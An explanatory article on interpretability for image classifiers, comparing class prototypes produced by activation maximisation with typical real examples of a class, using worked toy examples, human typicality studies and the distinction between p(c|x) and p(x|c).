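# Class prototypes made by activation maximisation and typical real examples of the same class

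## What is a class prototype made by activation maximisation?

Activation maximisation is a method for studying what an image classifier has learned. An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "ladybug" or "bell pepper". To apply the method, a researcher picks one class, starts from random noise or a blank image, and changes the pixels a little at a time to raise the score for that class. The resulting image is synthetic. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls it a prototype of the class, and Batra's lecture slides at Georgia Tech list such pictures as "prototypical" images for a class.

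In ordinary English, a prototypical dog is a dog much like other dogs. Activation maximisation searches only for an image with a high score and does not check whether it resembles members of the class. The image that a classifier scores highest may therefore differ from what it treats as a typical member. Testing this requires comparing the prototype with a typical example, a real image that represents the class well by a stated rule, such as its score or people's ratings. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose yearly competition used about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes.

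A class prototype made by activation maximisation is a synthetic image, optimised to raise a classifier's score for one class. Other branches of machine learning use the word "prototype" differently. In the networks that *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) analyses, prototypes are patches of training images, and the network classifies a new picture by how closely its parts match them. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) uses sets of learned vectors and displays each set through the training images that activate it most. In *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025), a class prototype is the average feature vector of pictures that a diffusion model generated for the class.

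### From pixels to class scores

A digital picture is a list of numbers. One well-known ImageNet network takes in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and produces 1,000 class scores (Krishna, 2025, *Visualizing and Understanding*). It computes the scores through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum to get its activation. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores fit the labels on the training pictures.

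The training labels assign a class to each unit in the last layer, but not to the hidden units in earlier layers. Researchers run activation maximisation on both kinds of unit, and they use "feature visualisation" for the wider practice of making images that strongly activate any part of a network. A finding about hidden units does not necessarily apply to units in the last layer.

The raw score for class $c$ is its logit, $s_c$. It can be any number, positive or negative. A function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

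$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the picture and the sum runs over all the classes.

The last ingredient is the gradient of a class score with respect to the input. It is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the score changes when that value rises slightly. A toy classifier in Batra's slides makes this concrete. It has four pixels and three classes, and its score for "dog" is

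$$s_{\text{dog}} = 1.5x_1 + 1.3x_2 + 2.1x_3 + 0x_4 + 3.2$$

In this linear example, a picture with pixel values 56, 231, 24 and 2 scores 437.9. The gradient of the score is (1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0), so brightening the third pixel raises the score most and changing the fourth has no effect. This gradient is the same for every picture, but in a deep network it changes from picture to picture, so the search must recompute it at each step. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, does this in one backward pass through the layers.

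### The search, step by step

Activation maximisation changes the picture while keeping the network's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the basic loop, which for a class output runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting image $x_0$, usually random noise or the average of the training images.
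2. Run it through the network and read off the score for the chosen class.
3. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: $x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\partial s_c/\partial x_t$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size.
5. Repeat until the score passes a threshold or the steps run out.

The code for activation maximisation is short. Fleuret's course handout *Optimizing inputs* starts from faint noise and takes 250 steps to raise the "paper towel" output of VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, with an added term that discourages edges. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps per image on four networks.

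With no other constraint the loop tends to produce noise that scores very well, so nearly everyone adds a regulariser, a term or procedure that steers the search away from some images. Montavon and colleagues give the basic objective in this form:

$$\max_x\;\log p(c\mid x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$ given image $x$. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability nears 0. The second term, $\lVert x\rVert^2$, is the sum of the squares of all the pixel values. Researchers usually subtract the average training image beforehand, so a value of zero means "same as the average" and the term measures how far the picture strays from it. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of straying. A large $\lambda$ keeps the picture close to the average, and a small one lets the class score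 dominate. In the loop, the penalty shrinks the whole image slightly at every step, while the gradient of the first term rebuilds whatever raises the probability. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the penalty amounts to an assumption about images, namely that they follow a bell curve centred on the average one. Real photographs do not, and Montavon and colleagues describe the results as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. (Later researchers replaced the squared norm with much stronger regularisers.)

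For the toy classifier, we can solve the problem by hand if we maximise the logit instead of the log-probability. The best image is then the list of weights divided by $2\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.005$, the "dog" prototype has pixel values 150, 130, 210 and 0, and it scores 838.2, nearly twice the score of the picture above. Because the prototype is the classifier's rescaled weights, pictures of dogs affect it only through their effect on the weights during training.

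There is no such formula for a deep network. The score, as a function of the pixels, has many local peaks, and gradient ascent finds one that may not be the highest. "The" prototype of a class therefore means the best image found by one run with a particular starting point, step size and $\lambda$.

This simple version is still in use. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) maximises the logit minus $\lambda$ times the squared norm, then keeps only the score and discards the picture. It assumes that a model trained on very few images of a class cannot reach a high logit for that class, however the search is run.

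### Logit or probability?

Many authors maximise the logit $s_c$ instead of $\log p(c\mid x)$, which Montavon and colleagues use. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave the standard reason, which is that a probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. For example, if three classes all have a logit of 2, each has a probability of one third. Raising the first logit to 6 increases its probability to 0.965. Lowering the other two to −2 instead has the same effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. An image that raised the probability of "ladybug" in the second way would contain no more evidence of a ladybug than the noise it started from.

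Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability as well, reported that the results were "not visually prominent", and took this as confirmation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from logits but were less sure why. Perhaps the softmax is simply hard to optimise through. The gradients make this plausible:

| Quantity maximised | Gradient with respect to the image |
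|---|---|
| logit $s_c$ | $\nabla s_c$ |
| log-probability $\log p_c$ | $\nabla s_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla s_j$ |
| probability $p_c$ | $p_c\,(\nabla s_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla s_j)$ |

The gradients of the probability and its logarithm point in the same direction, and both reward lowering the scores of rival classes. They differ only in that the probability's gradient is multiplied by $p_c$. When starting from noise with 1,000 classes, that factor may be around 0.001, which makes each step about a thousand times smaller. If the log-probability gives good images and the probability does not, lowering rival scores cannot fully explain the bad images. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues report that the log-probability worked well, and they suspect that bad conditioning caused the earlier failures. *DAM* (2024), which makes prototypes for classifiers of 3D shapes, compared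 all three quantities and found the log-probability clearly best. It scored 1.781 on a measure of representativeness and diversity with a minimum of 1.0, against 1.134 for the probability, though it reached the target class less often. However, Olah and colleagues tried a mathematically equivalent way around the softmax problem and saw no improvement over raw probabilities. Much of this evidence comes from people judging images by eye, and it does not settle the question.

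There is a further difference at the top of the scale. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked both quantities while an algorithm altered images to fool a classifier, and the probability flattened out near its maximum while the logit went on rising. A search on the logit has no such ceiling. (Some papers use "logit" for a different quantity, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which also has no ceiling. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) uses it to rank image crops whose probabilities are all close to 1.)

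Maximising the logit can also raise the logits of similar classes, sometimes above the target's. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image made for "hartebeest", which is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well because the two antelopes look alike. A logit prototype may therefore contain many features that the class shares with similar classes, whereas a log-probability prototype tends to emphasise features that distinguish the class. Neither objective includes a term for how common a feature is among real members of the class.

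### Hidden units in 2009, ImageNet classes in 2013

The name "activation maximization" comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They worked mainly with networks trained without labels, which had hidden units but no class outputs to maximise. One dataset held 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits, and the other held 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. They rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the data instead of adding a penalty. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit, and to their surprise most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This was no longer true with patches of 20 by 20 pixels. In the third layer, some of the patterns for digits looked like "pseudo-digits", and some units trained on natural patches responded to corners.

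Erhan and colleagues had considered a simpler approach, collecting the real inputs that activate a unit most, but they did not know how many to keep, how to combine them, or which part of each input mattered. One of their networks could also generate inputs, so they compared the maximised images with samples drawn while a hidden unit was fixed in the "on" state. The samples looked like training examples, while the maximised images looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the maximised images might describe the unit more accurately, since a sample also reflects all the other units. Their 2009 comparison already showed a gap between an input that maximises a unit's activation and a typical input, though only for hidden units in small networks and without an objective measure.

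Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and looked for the unit that best separated faces from other things. It was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They showed the 48 test images that activated the unit most, alongside a synthetic image optimised to activate it, and interpreted both as showing faces. They also noted that the top real images may reflect noise and that optimisation can stop at a local peak. The agreement is encouraging but not very surprising, because they had picked this unit for its response to faces.

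Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classes. Their network had been trained on labelled images, so they knew which output corresponded to which class. It had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and for 17.7% of validation images the correct class was not among its top five predictions. They started from a zero image, maximised the class's logit minus $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the image, and added the average training image to the result.

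In the caption to their pictures, they point out that "different aspects of class appearance" end up in a single image. *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (2016) similarly describes class-maximising images for ImageNet as superpositions of various poses of the object, and Nguyen and colleagues mention bits of several bell peppers scattered over one picture where one would expect a single pepper. Because such images looked faint and fragmentary, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new regularisers to make them more recognisable.

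Simonyan and colleagues made two claims about their images. They first described each image as "representative of the class in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model", which is close to true by construction, since the search selects for a high class score. Later in the paper, they made a much stronger claim about what the network has learned, saying that the same image depicts "the notion of a class, memorised by a ConvNet". They supported this claim with images for several classes but did not compare them with real members of those classes.

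## Which real images count as typical of a class?

Checking the claim that Simonyan and colleagues made about their images requires comparing each synthetic image with real members of its class. Those members are hard to choose because an ImageNet class has around 1,300 training photographs, and they vary a lot. A banana may be green, spotted, sliced or in a crate with many others. A photograph might count as typical because the classifier gives it a very high score, because it lies close to the average of its class inside the network, or because people consider it a good example. "Typical" might also describe a small set of photographs that together match the whole class. These definitions can lead to quite different choices.

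### Score, centrality and human ratings

Top-scoring examples are the easiest to get. A researcher runs every image in a collection through the classifier, sorts them by their score for the class, and keeps the first few. Nguyen and colleagues describe keeping the top nine as common practice. The logit is a safer score to sort by than the probability, because probabilities bunch up near 1. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) report in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* that most images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, get a probability of 0.999 or higher, even wrongly labelled ones.

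Finding a central example requires access to the inside of the network. For each of the $n$ images of class $c$, the researcher records the activations at one chosen layer as a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, and averages the lists:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)$$

The central example is the image whose list lies nearest to $\mu_c$. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, averaged over all 1,300 training images of each class they studied. Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, used 100 to 200 images per label. Both measured nearness by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which ignores their lengths as vectors. Which image is central depends on the layer and the distance measure, and there is no obviously correct choice of either.

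The remaining option is to ask people which images are typical, without using the classifier. Lake and colleagues asked participants "How well does this picture fit your idea or image of the category?" and had them answer on a scale from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). Günther and colleagues gathered five images for each label and had people pick the most and the least typical.

A small example shows how the rules can give different results. Suppose the class "banana" has five images and the network represents each one by two features, the amount of yellow peel and the number of fruits lying side by side. The class score is three times the first feature plus the second. The numbers are invented, and 7 is the best rating.

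| Image | Features | Class score | Distance from average | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crate full of ripe bananas | (9, 8) | 35 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| B: one yellow banana on a white table | (7, 1) | 22 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| C: half-ripe bunch on a kitchen counter | (5, 5) | 20 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| D: green bunch | (3, 5) | 14 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| E: sliced banana in a bowl | (1, 1) | 4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The average of the five feature lists is (5, 4). The crate is the top-scoring example because it has the most of both features. The half-ripe bunch is the most central by straight-line distance, and people prefer the single yellow banana. If we measure centrality by cosine instead, the crate is also the most central (0.999, against 0.994 for the bunch). Its features are almost twice as large as the average ones but in nearly the same proportion, and cosine depends only on proportion.

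### Sets that match the whole class

None of these rules represents a class with several forms well. The sliced banana belongs to the class, but it ranks last by score and by rating and second to last by distance. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed MMD-critic, a method that chooses a small set of images instead of a single best one. They call the chosen images "prototypes", but "representatives" is less confusing because these are real images from the data.

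MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. It needs a kernel $k(x,x')$, which is a function that gives the similarity of two images. A common choice falls from 1 for identical images towards 0 for very different ones. For a class $X$ of $n$ images and a set $S$ of $m$ representatives drawn from it,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,S)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j\in X}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i\in X,\,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

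MMD-critic looks for the set of at most $m_*$ images that minimises this quantity. The first term does not depend on the choice of images. The second lowers the total when the representatives resemble many members of the class, and the third raises it when they resemble one another, so a near-duplicate of an image already in the set adds little. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the method uses a greedy search, repeatedly adding the image that lowers the total most until the set is full. For suitable kernels the objective is submodular, which roughly means that adding a given image helps less as the set grows. This guarantees that the greedy answer is not far from the best one.

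With the kernel $k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2/20}$, the first representative of the five bananas is the half-ripe bunch, which brings MMD² to 0.34. Adding the yellow banana would lower it to 0.20, but adding the sliced banana lowers it to 0.13, so the sliced banana is the second representative. It has the lowest score of the five and is selected because the bunch represents it so poorly.

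The "critic" in the name refers to a further step. Once the representatives are in place, the witness function

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in X}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

compares how well the whole class and the representatives cover the neighbourhood of an image $x$. Images where the two differ most become "criticisms", and an extra term keeps these from all being alike. In the example the first criticism is the crate, at 0.15, while the yellow banana and the green bunch come to about 0.09 in size. So the top-scoring image is here the one that the representatives describe worst. I chose the numbers to make that possible, of course, and nothing guarantees it in a real class.

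Here, one representative stands for four of the five images, and the other stands for only the sliced banana. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) describes ProtoDash, a successor to MMD-critic that deals with this imbalance by giving each representative its own weight. Neither method needs a classifier. If the features come from one, the set of representatives reflects how that network arranges the class; otherwise, it describes only the data.

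### Do class scores follow human ratings?

Lake and colleagues tested whether networks trained only to predict labels would also reproduce people's sense of what is typical. For each of eight ImageNet classes, they used Google to find 16 photographs outside the training set, so that no image would score higher because a network had trained on it. They aimed for as much variety as possible, with a single large object in plain view. Thirty people in the United States rated every picture for typicality. The researchers compared the average ratings with the class scores of three networks, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and of an older system built on SIFT, a set of hand-designed image features.

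The measure of agreement is rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for class probabilities.

| Class | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | SIFT system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
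| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The networks did far better than the SIFT system but fell well short of the agreement among participants, whose ratings correlated at 0.92 between two random halves of the group. Logits did about as well as probabilities, with average correlations of 0.65, 0.67 and 0.69. Distance from the class average did equally well for OverFeat and AlexNet, at 0.67 in the top layer, and worse in earlier layers. On this evidence, images with high scores tend to lie near the class average and to be rated highly by people.

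In the exceptions, people and OverFeat disagreed about which images were typical. People rated bananas by how close they were to an ideal yellow banana without spots, but OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly as bananas near that ideal. People thought bed pillows were more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat ranked them the other way round, perhaps because the ImageNet training set contains oddly few bed pillows. Some images scored low because the network chose another class, labelling a red bathtub as a dining table and a blue mug as a bucket. Lake and colleagues do not explain the poor result for teapots.

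I would not lean on any single row of the table.

With 16 pictures per class, a true correlation of 0.67 would produce measured values from about 0.26 to 0.88. The averages are more reliable, but deliberately choosing varied photographs probably raised them. It is easier to rank a bed pillow against a novelty cushion than to rank two bed pillows. Even if the correlation is good over the whole range, the picture with the highest score may not be one that people find typical.

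Later tests on more networks have been less favourable. Günther and colleagues took 26 networks, with accuracies from 55% to 80% on ImageNet, and compared the cosine between an image and its class average with 902 people's typicality ratings of 7,500 image-label pairs. The highest rank correlation for any layer was 0.400, in DarkNet-53, from 2017. A layer of VGG-M-2048, a much less accurate network from 2014, reached 0.392. Across all their behavioural measures, more accurate networks did no better. Günther and colleagues speculate that training for accuracy favours fine details that separate similar classes, while people judge by overall shape.

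The two studies differ in ways that would lower the second figure, which could explain some of the fall from 0.67 to 0.40. Günther and colleagues used 1,500 labels, but the networks have only 1,000 classes, so at least a third of the labels had no output of their own. People also compared each image only with four others under the same label, whereas the correlation pools all the labels. The best of five poor examples can therefore get a high rating even though it is far from its class average.

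*Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021) conflicts more directly with Lake and colleagues' findings. In experiments with VGG16 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, images with the same class score often differed in how typical they looked, but images looked less typical the further they lay from the centre of their class. This can happen because the class score is a sum of weighted features, so very different combinations of features can produce similar totals, like the 22 for the single banana and the 20 for the bunch in the example above. Still, Lake and colleagues had ratings from 30 people and found no difference between the two measures, so the evidence for preferring centrality is suggestive at best.

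Psychologists also use "typicality" for kinds of thing, as when people call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, compared models with people on 27 concepts and found that language models matched people's typicality judgements better than vision models did. Their result doesn't show which images are typical, because a photograph of a typical bird, such as a robin, can still be a poor picture of one.

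### Five measures of a well-represented image

Carlini and colleagues approached the question from the side of the training data. They deliberately left "well represented" undefined, computed five different measures of it, and looked at where these agreed:

- Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change they could find that makes the classifier switch its answer. A well-represented image should need a large one.
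- Retraining distance is the change in a model's output for an image after further training on data that does not include it. A well-represented image should hardly be affected, because others like it remain.
- Ensemble agreement is how closely many models, of different sizes and with different training subsets, agree on the image.
- Confidence is the average of the highest probability that those models give to any class, whether or not it is the right one.
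- The privacy measure uses models whose training adds noise and limits the influence of any single image. It records the strictest such limit at which models still classify the image reliably.

The five measures correlated strongly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. Agreement and confidence correlated most closely, as expected, since they use the same kind of ensemble. Adversarial distance correlated closely with retraining distance on the three smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it correlated most closely with agreement and confidence.

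For the human comparison, 400 people saw grids of nine random images from one class and picked either the best or the worst. Their choices tended to agree with all five measures. With MNIST digits, for instance, 25% of the images picked as worst were in the bottom tenth by adversarial distance, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The study did not include ImageNet, so it provides little evidence about large photographs.

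In a side study, 50 people who saw the same grids agreed 80% of the time on the worst image but only 27% of the time on the best, against 11% for random choice. This is consistent with the high reliability that Lake and colleagues found, because people can agree on an ordering from odd pictures to good ones and still have no common favourite among the good ones. The choice of a single "most typical" photograph to compare with a class prototype is therefore rather arbitrary, and a group of highly rated photographs would be a sounder basis.

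Carlini and colleagues also found that some Fashion-MNIST "shirts" that look like dresses or shorts had high confidence and agreement but did badly on the other measures. The models had apparently memorised them as exceptions, so high confidence and agreement do not show that an image resembles the rest of its class. Images that did badly only on the privacy measure tended to be uncommon but legitimate forms, including every "1" with serifs in the MNIST training set. Carlini and colleagues use the term "canonical prototypes" for real images that did well on all five measures.

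These measures gave much the same ranking when the researchers changed the network's architecture, and they rejected two candidate measures that did not. This consistency is useful for describing a dataset but a drawback for studying one particular classifier, because a measure that hardly changes between networks cannot show what is peculiar to that classifier. *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2022) offers a similar measure, based on how much an image's gradients vary. Images with low variance had plainer backgrounds and showed the object from more usual viewpoints.

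### What a top-scoring set leaves out

Nine images are 0.7% of a class of 1,300. Such a set leaves out everything in the middle of the range and the images that the classifier recognises only weakly. The red bathtub and the blue mug would never appear in it, although they show which features lower a score and which other classes compete.

Less common facets disappear much faster than their numbers suggest. Suppose that a fifth of the banana photographs show sliced fruit, that scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the sliced ones score one standard deviation lower on average. A random nine would include 1.8 sliced bananas on average. The top nine would include about 0.1, so roughly ten out of eleven such sets would contain none, and a reader would have no hint that the classifier recognises sliced bananas at all. Nguyen and colleagues warn of this for units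 in general: the top nine may reflect only one of several types of feature that activate a unit. (Some methods set out to show several facets on purpose.)

Erhan and colleagues' worry about which part of a real input matters applies here too. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or the branch. *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (Mann, 2024) builds on Catherine Elgin's theory of how examples work to give a philosophical account of what goes wrong in such cases. An example has countless features but draws attention to only some. To learn from it, a viewer must work out which features those are and which group of images shares them, such as all robin images, typical ones or a small minority. The picture alone usually doesn't show which group it represents, because that depends on how someone chose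 it.

Mann separates samples from exemplars. A sample is an example that is easy to misread, such as a photograph of an unusual bird with several other birds around it. An exemplar is an example chosen or made to prevent misreading, like a field guide drawing that shows a typical bird and emphasises its distinguishing marks. She argues that most methods for explaining image classifiers produce samples. A top-scoring photograph shown without comment is a sample, because a viewer may easily take it for an ordinary member of the class. Stating the selection rule helps prevent this, as does showing a similar class for contrast, such as a red-breasted flycatcher beside a robin.

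The photograph people rate highest is not necessarily the best exemplar, because Mann is concerned with why a given classifier puts images in a class, and the classifier can be wrong. A spotless yellow banana fits what people have in mind, but the greenish plantain that OverFeat scored about as highly is more informative about OverFeat, since it suggests that the network depends less on the colour yellow than people do.

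## Should the image with the highest class score be a typical one?

OverFeat learned to distinguish bananas from other things, but its training did not require it to estimate how common greenish plantains are among pictures of bananas. A classifier learns to estimate $p(c\mid x)$, the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$. Typicality concerns $p(x\mid c)$, which describes how common images like $x$ are among the members of class $c$. A sharp photograph of a lemon on a snowfield clearly shows a lemon, so its $p(c\mid x)$ is near 1, but its $p(x\mid c)$ is very low because few lemon photographs look like it.

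*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) derives the exact $p(c\mid x)$ for a simplified model of images in which an object sits at an unknown position. No other classifier achieves a lower cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With unlimited data, a network converges to this $p(c\mid x)$ if it is flexible enough and its training succeeds. The loss depends on the probabilities the classifier gives to the labels, not on how ordinary each image is.

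The quantities $p(c\mid x)$ and $p(x\mid c)$ are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same label. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) compares two labelling rules. The Bayes rule picks the class with the highest $p(c\mid x)$, while the maximum likelihood rule picks the class with the highest $p(x\mid c)$, which is the class for which the input is most typical. The rules always agree if all classes are equally common. Activation maximisation, however, fixes the class and compares images, which the two quantities can rank very differently.

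### Turning one into the other

Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{p(c\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how common images like $x$ are overall, and $p(c)$ is the share of images that belong to class $c$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x\mid c)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(x)-\log p(c)$$

The last term is the same for every image, so maximising $\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(x)$ finds the peak of $p(x\mid c)$. Montavon and colleagues use this result to argue for replacing the squared-norm penalty with a model of $p(x)$. The prototype is then the most likely input for the class, apart from errors in the classifier and the model of $p(x)$.

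The regulariser thus takes the place of $\log p(x)$. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* points out that omitting the regulariser is equivalent to assuming a uniform $p(x)$, under which a screen of static is as likely as a photograph.

### Lemons and oranges

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose there are only two classes, lemons and oranges, which are equally common, and each image has two features. Feature $x_1$ is colour, positive for yellow and negative for orange, and $x_2$ measures how dimpled the peel is. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The average lemon is (1, 3) and the average orange is (−1, 3).

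The log odds of "lemon" against "orange" are the difference between the two log densities. The dimples cancel because both fruits have the same amount on average, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(\text{lemon}\mid x)}{p(\text{orange}\mid x)}=-\tfrac12(x_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(x_1+1)^2=2x_1$$

so that $p(\text{lemon}\mid x)=1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$. The average lemon gets a probability of only 0.88, because some oranges are just as yellow.

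With no penalty, the search never reaches a maximum, because more yellow always raises the probability, which is already 0.99995 at $x_1=5$. The dimples stay at their starting value, since changing them has no effect on the score.

We now subtract 0.01 times the squared norm from the log-probability, as in the basic objective of Montavon and colleagues. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $x_1$ is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "lemon", and the gradient of the penalty is $0.02x_1$. The two are equal at about $x_1=1.96$. Only the penalty depends on the dimples, so $x_2$ falls to 0. The resulting prototype, (1.96, 0), is nearly twice as yellow as the average lemon and has a perfectly smooth peel. The classifier gives it a probability of 0.98.

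Replacing the penalty with the true $\log p(x)$ changes the result to (1, 3), the average lemon. The overall density $p(x)$ is highest at (0, 3), halfway between the two fruits, so it pulls the colour back towards orange. At $x_1=1$ that pull is 0.24, which equals the classifier's pull towards yellow. The dimple value ends up at 3 because fruit with smooth peel is rare.

The last column of the table compares each solution's density among lemons with that of the average lemon.

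| Quantity maximised | Best image | Probability of "lemon" | Relative density among lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p(c\mid x)$ | none | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| $\log p(c\mid x)-0.01\lVert x\rVert^2$ | (1.96, 0) | 0.98 | 0.007 |
| $5\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(x)$ | (1.43, 3) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| $\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(x)$ | (1, 3) | 0.88 | 1 |
| $\log p(x)$ | (0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The classifier gives a fruit at (0, 3) a 50% chance of being a lemon, but lemons like it are more than 80 times as common as lemons like the penalised prototype.

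The row with a factor of 5 represents a compromise that is common in image generation. Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, study the distribution proportional to $p(x\mid c)^{\omega}p(x)^{1-\omega}$. By Bayes' rule this is proportional to $p(c\mid x)^{\omega}p(x)$, so $\omega$ is the weight on the classifier term. In the example, a weight of 5 keeps the dimples and moderately exaggerates the colour. The exaggeration grows slowly from there, to $x_1=2.45$ for a weight of 100 and about 5.4 for a weight of 100,000. Such large weights do occur. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* gives the classifier and the image model separate multipliers, because this worked better in practice, and one version uses 1 for the classifier and 0.00001 for the image model. (That version searches over codes for a generator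 network instead of pixels.)

Maximising the logit gives a different result again. One possible pair of logits for this example is $x_1+3x_2-5$ for lemons and $-x_1+3x_2-5$ for oranges. With the same penalty, the lemon prototype is (50, 150), which has enormous dimples. But the logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$ give exactly the same probabilities for every image, and their lemon prototype is (50, 0). So two classifiers with identical probabilities can differ in whether their logit prototypes show a shared feature. Penalising large weights during training, a common practice, favours the second pair.

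### The peak of a class is not a typical member

Suppose a researcher has a perfect model of $p(x)$ and finds the exact peak of $p(x\mid c)$ for the class "lemon". With two features, each with a variance of 1, that peak is a reasonable choice of typical lemon, since 39% of lemons lie within a distance of 1 from it. With 100 such features, almost no lemons lie that close to the peak.

The squared distance from the average is a sum of 100 squared deviations, each equal to 1 on average, so it comes to about 100 and the distance itself is about 10. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) reports that just over 84% of samples lie between 9 and 11 from the average, and only about 0.2% lie closer than 8. The chance that a sample lies within 1 of the average is roughly 1 in $10^{80}$.

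This is consistent with the density being highest at the average. A case study for Stan, a statistical modelling language, explains that density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the peak. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 10 has $10^{100}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. The density at the average is only about $5\times10^{21}$ times the density at a distance of 10, which is far too little to offset the difference in volume.

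The same thing happens with details that an image either has or lacks. If each of 100 independent details is present in 90% of lemon pictures, the most likely combination has all 100, but only about one picture in 38,000 has them all. An ordinary picture lacks about ten. Vowels gives a human example from the United States Air Force, where Gilbert Daniels looked for the average man among 4,063 men and found nobody who was close to average on all ten body measurements.

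Information theory has a formal definition of typicality that excludes such peaks. The entropy $H$ is the average value of $-\log p(x)$ over random samples. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) gives the definition for a sequence of samples; for a single image, it calls $x$ typical if

$$\lvert H+\log p(x)\rvert\le\varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. A typical image therefore has close to the average log density, and an image can fail the test by being too likely. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) works this out for a bell curve in $d$ dimensions. With a variance of 1 and distance $r$ from the average, the left-hand side is $\tfrac12\lvert d-r^2\rvert$. It is zero at $r=\sqrt d$. The average itself misses by $d/2$, which is 1 for two features and 50 for a hundred.

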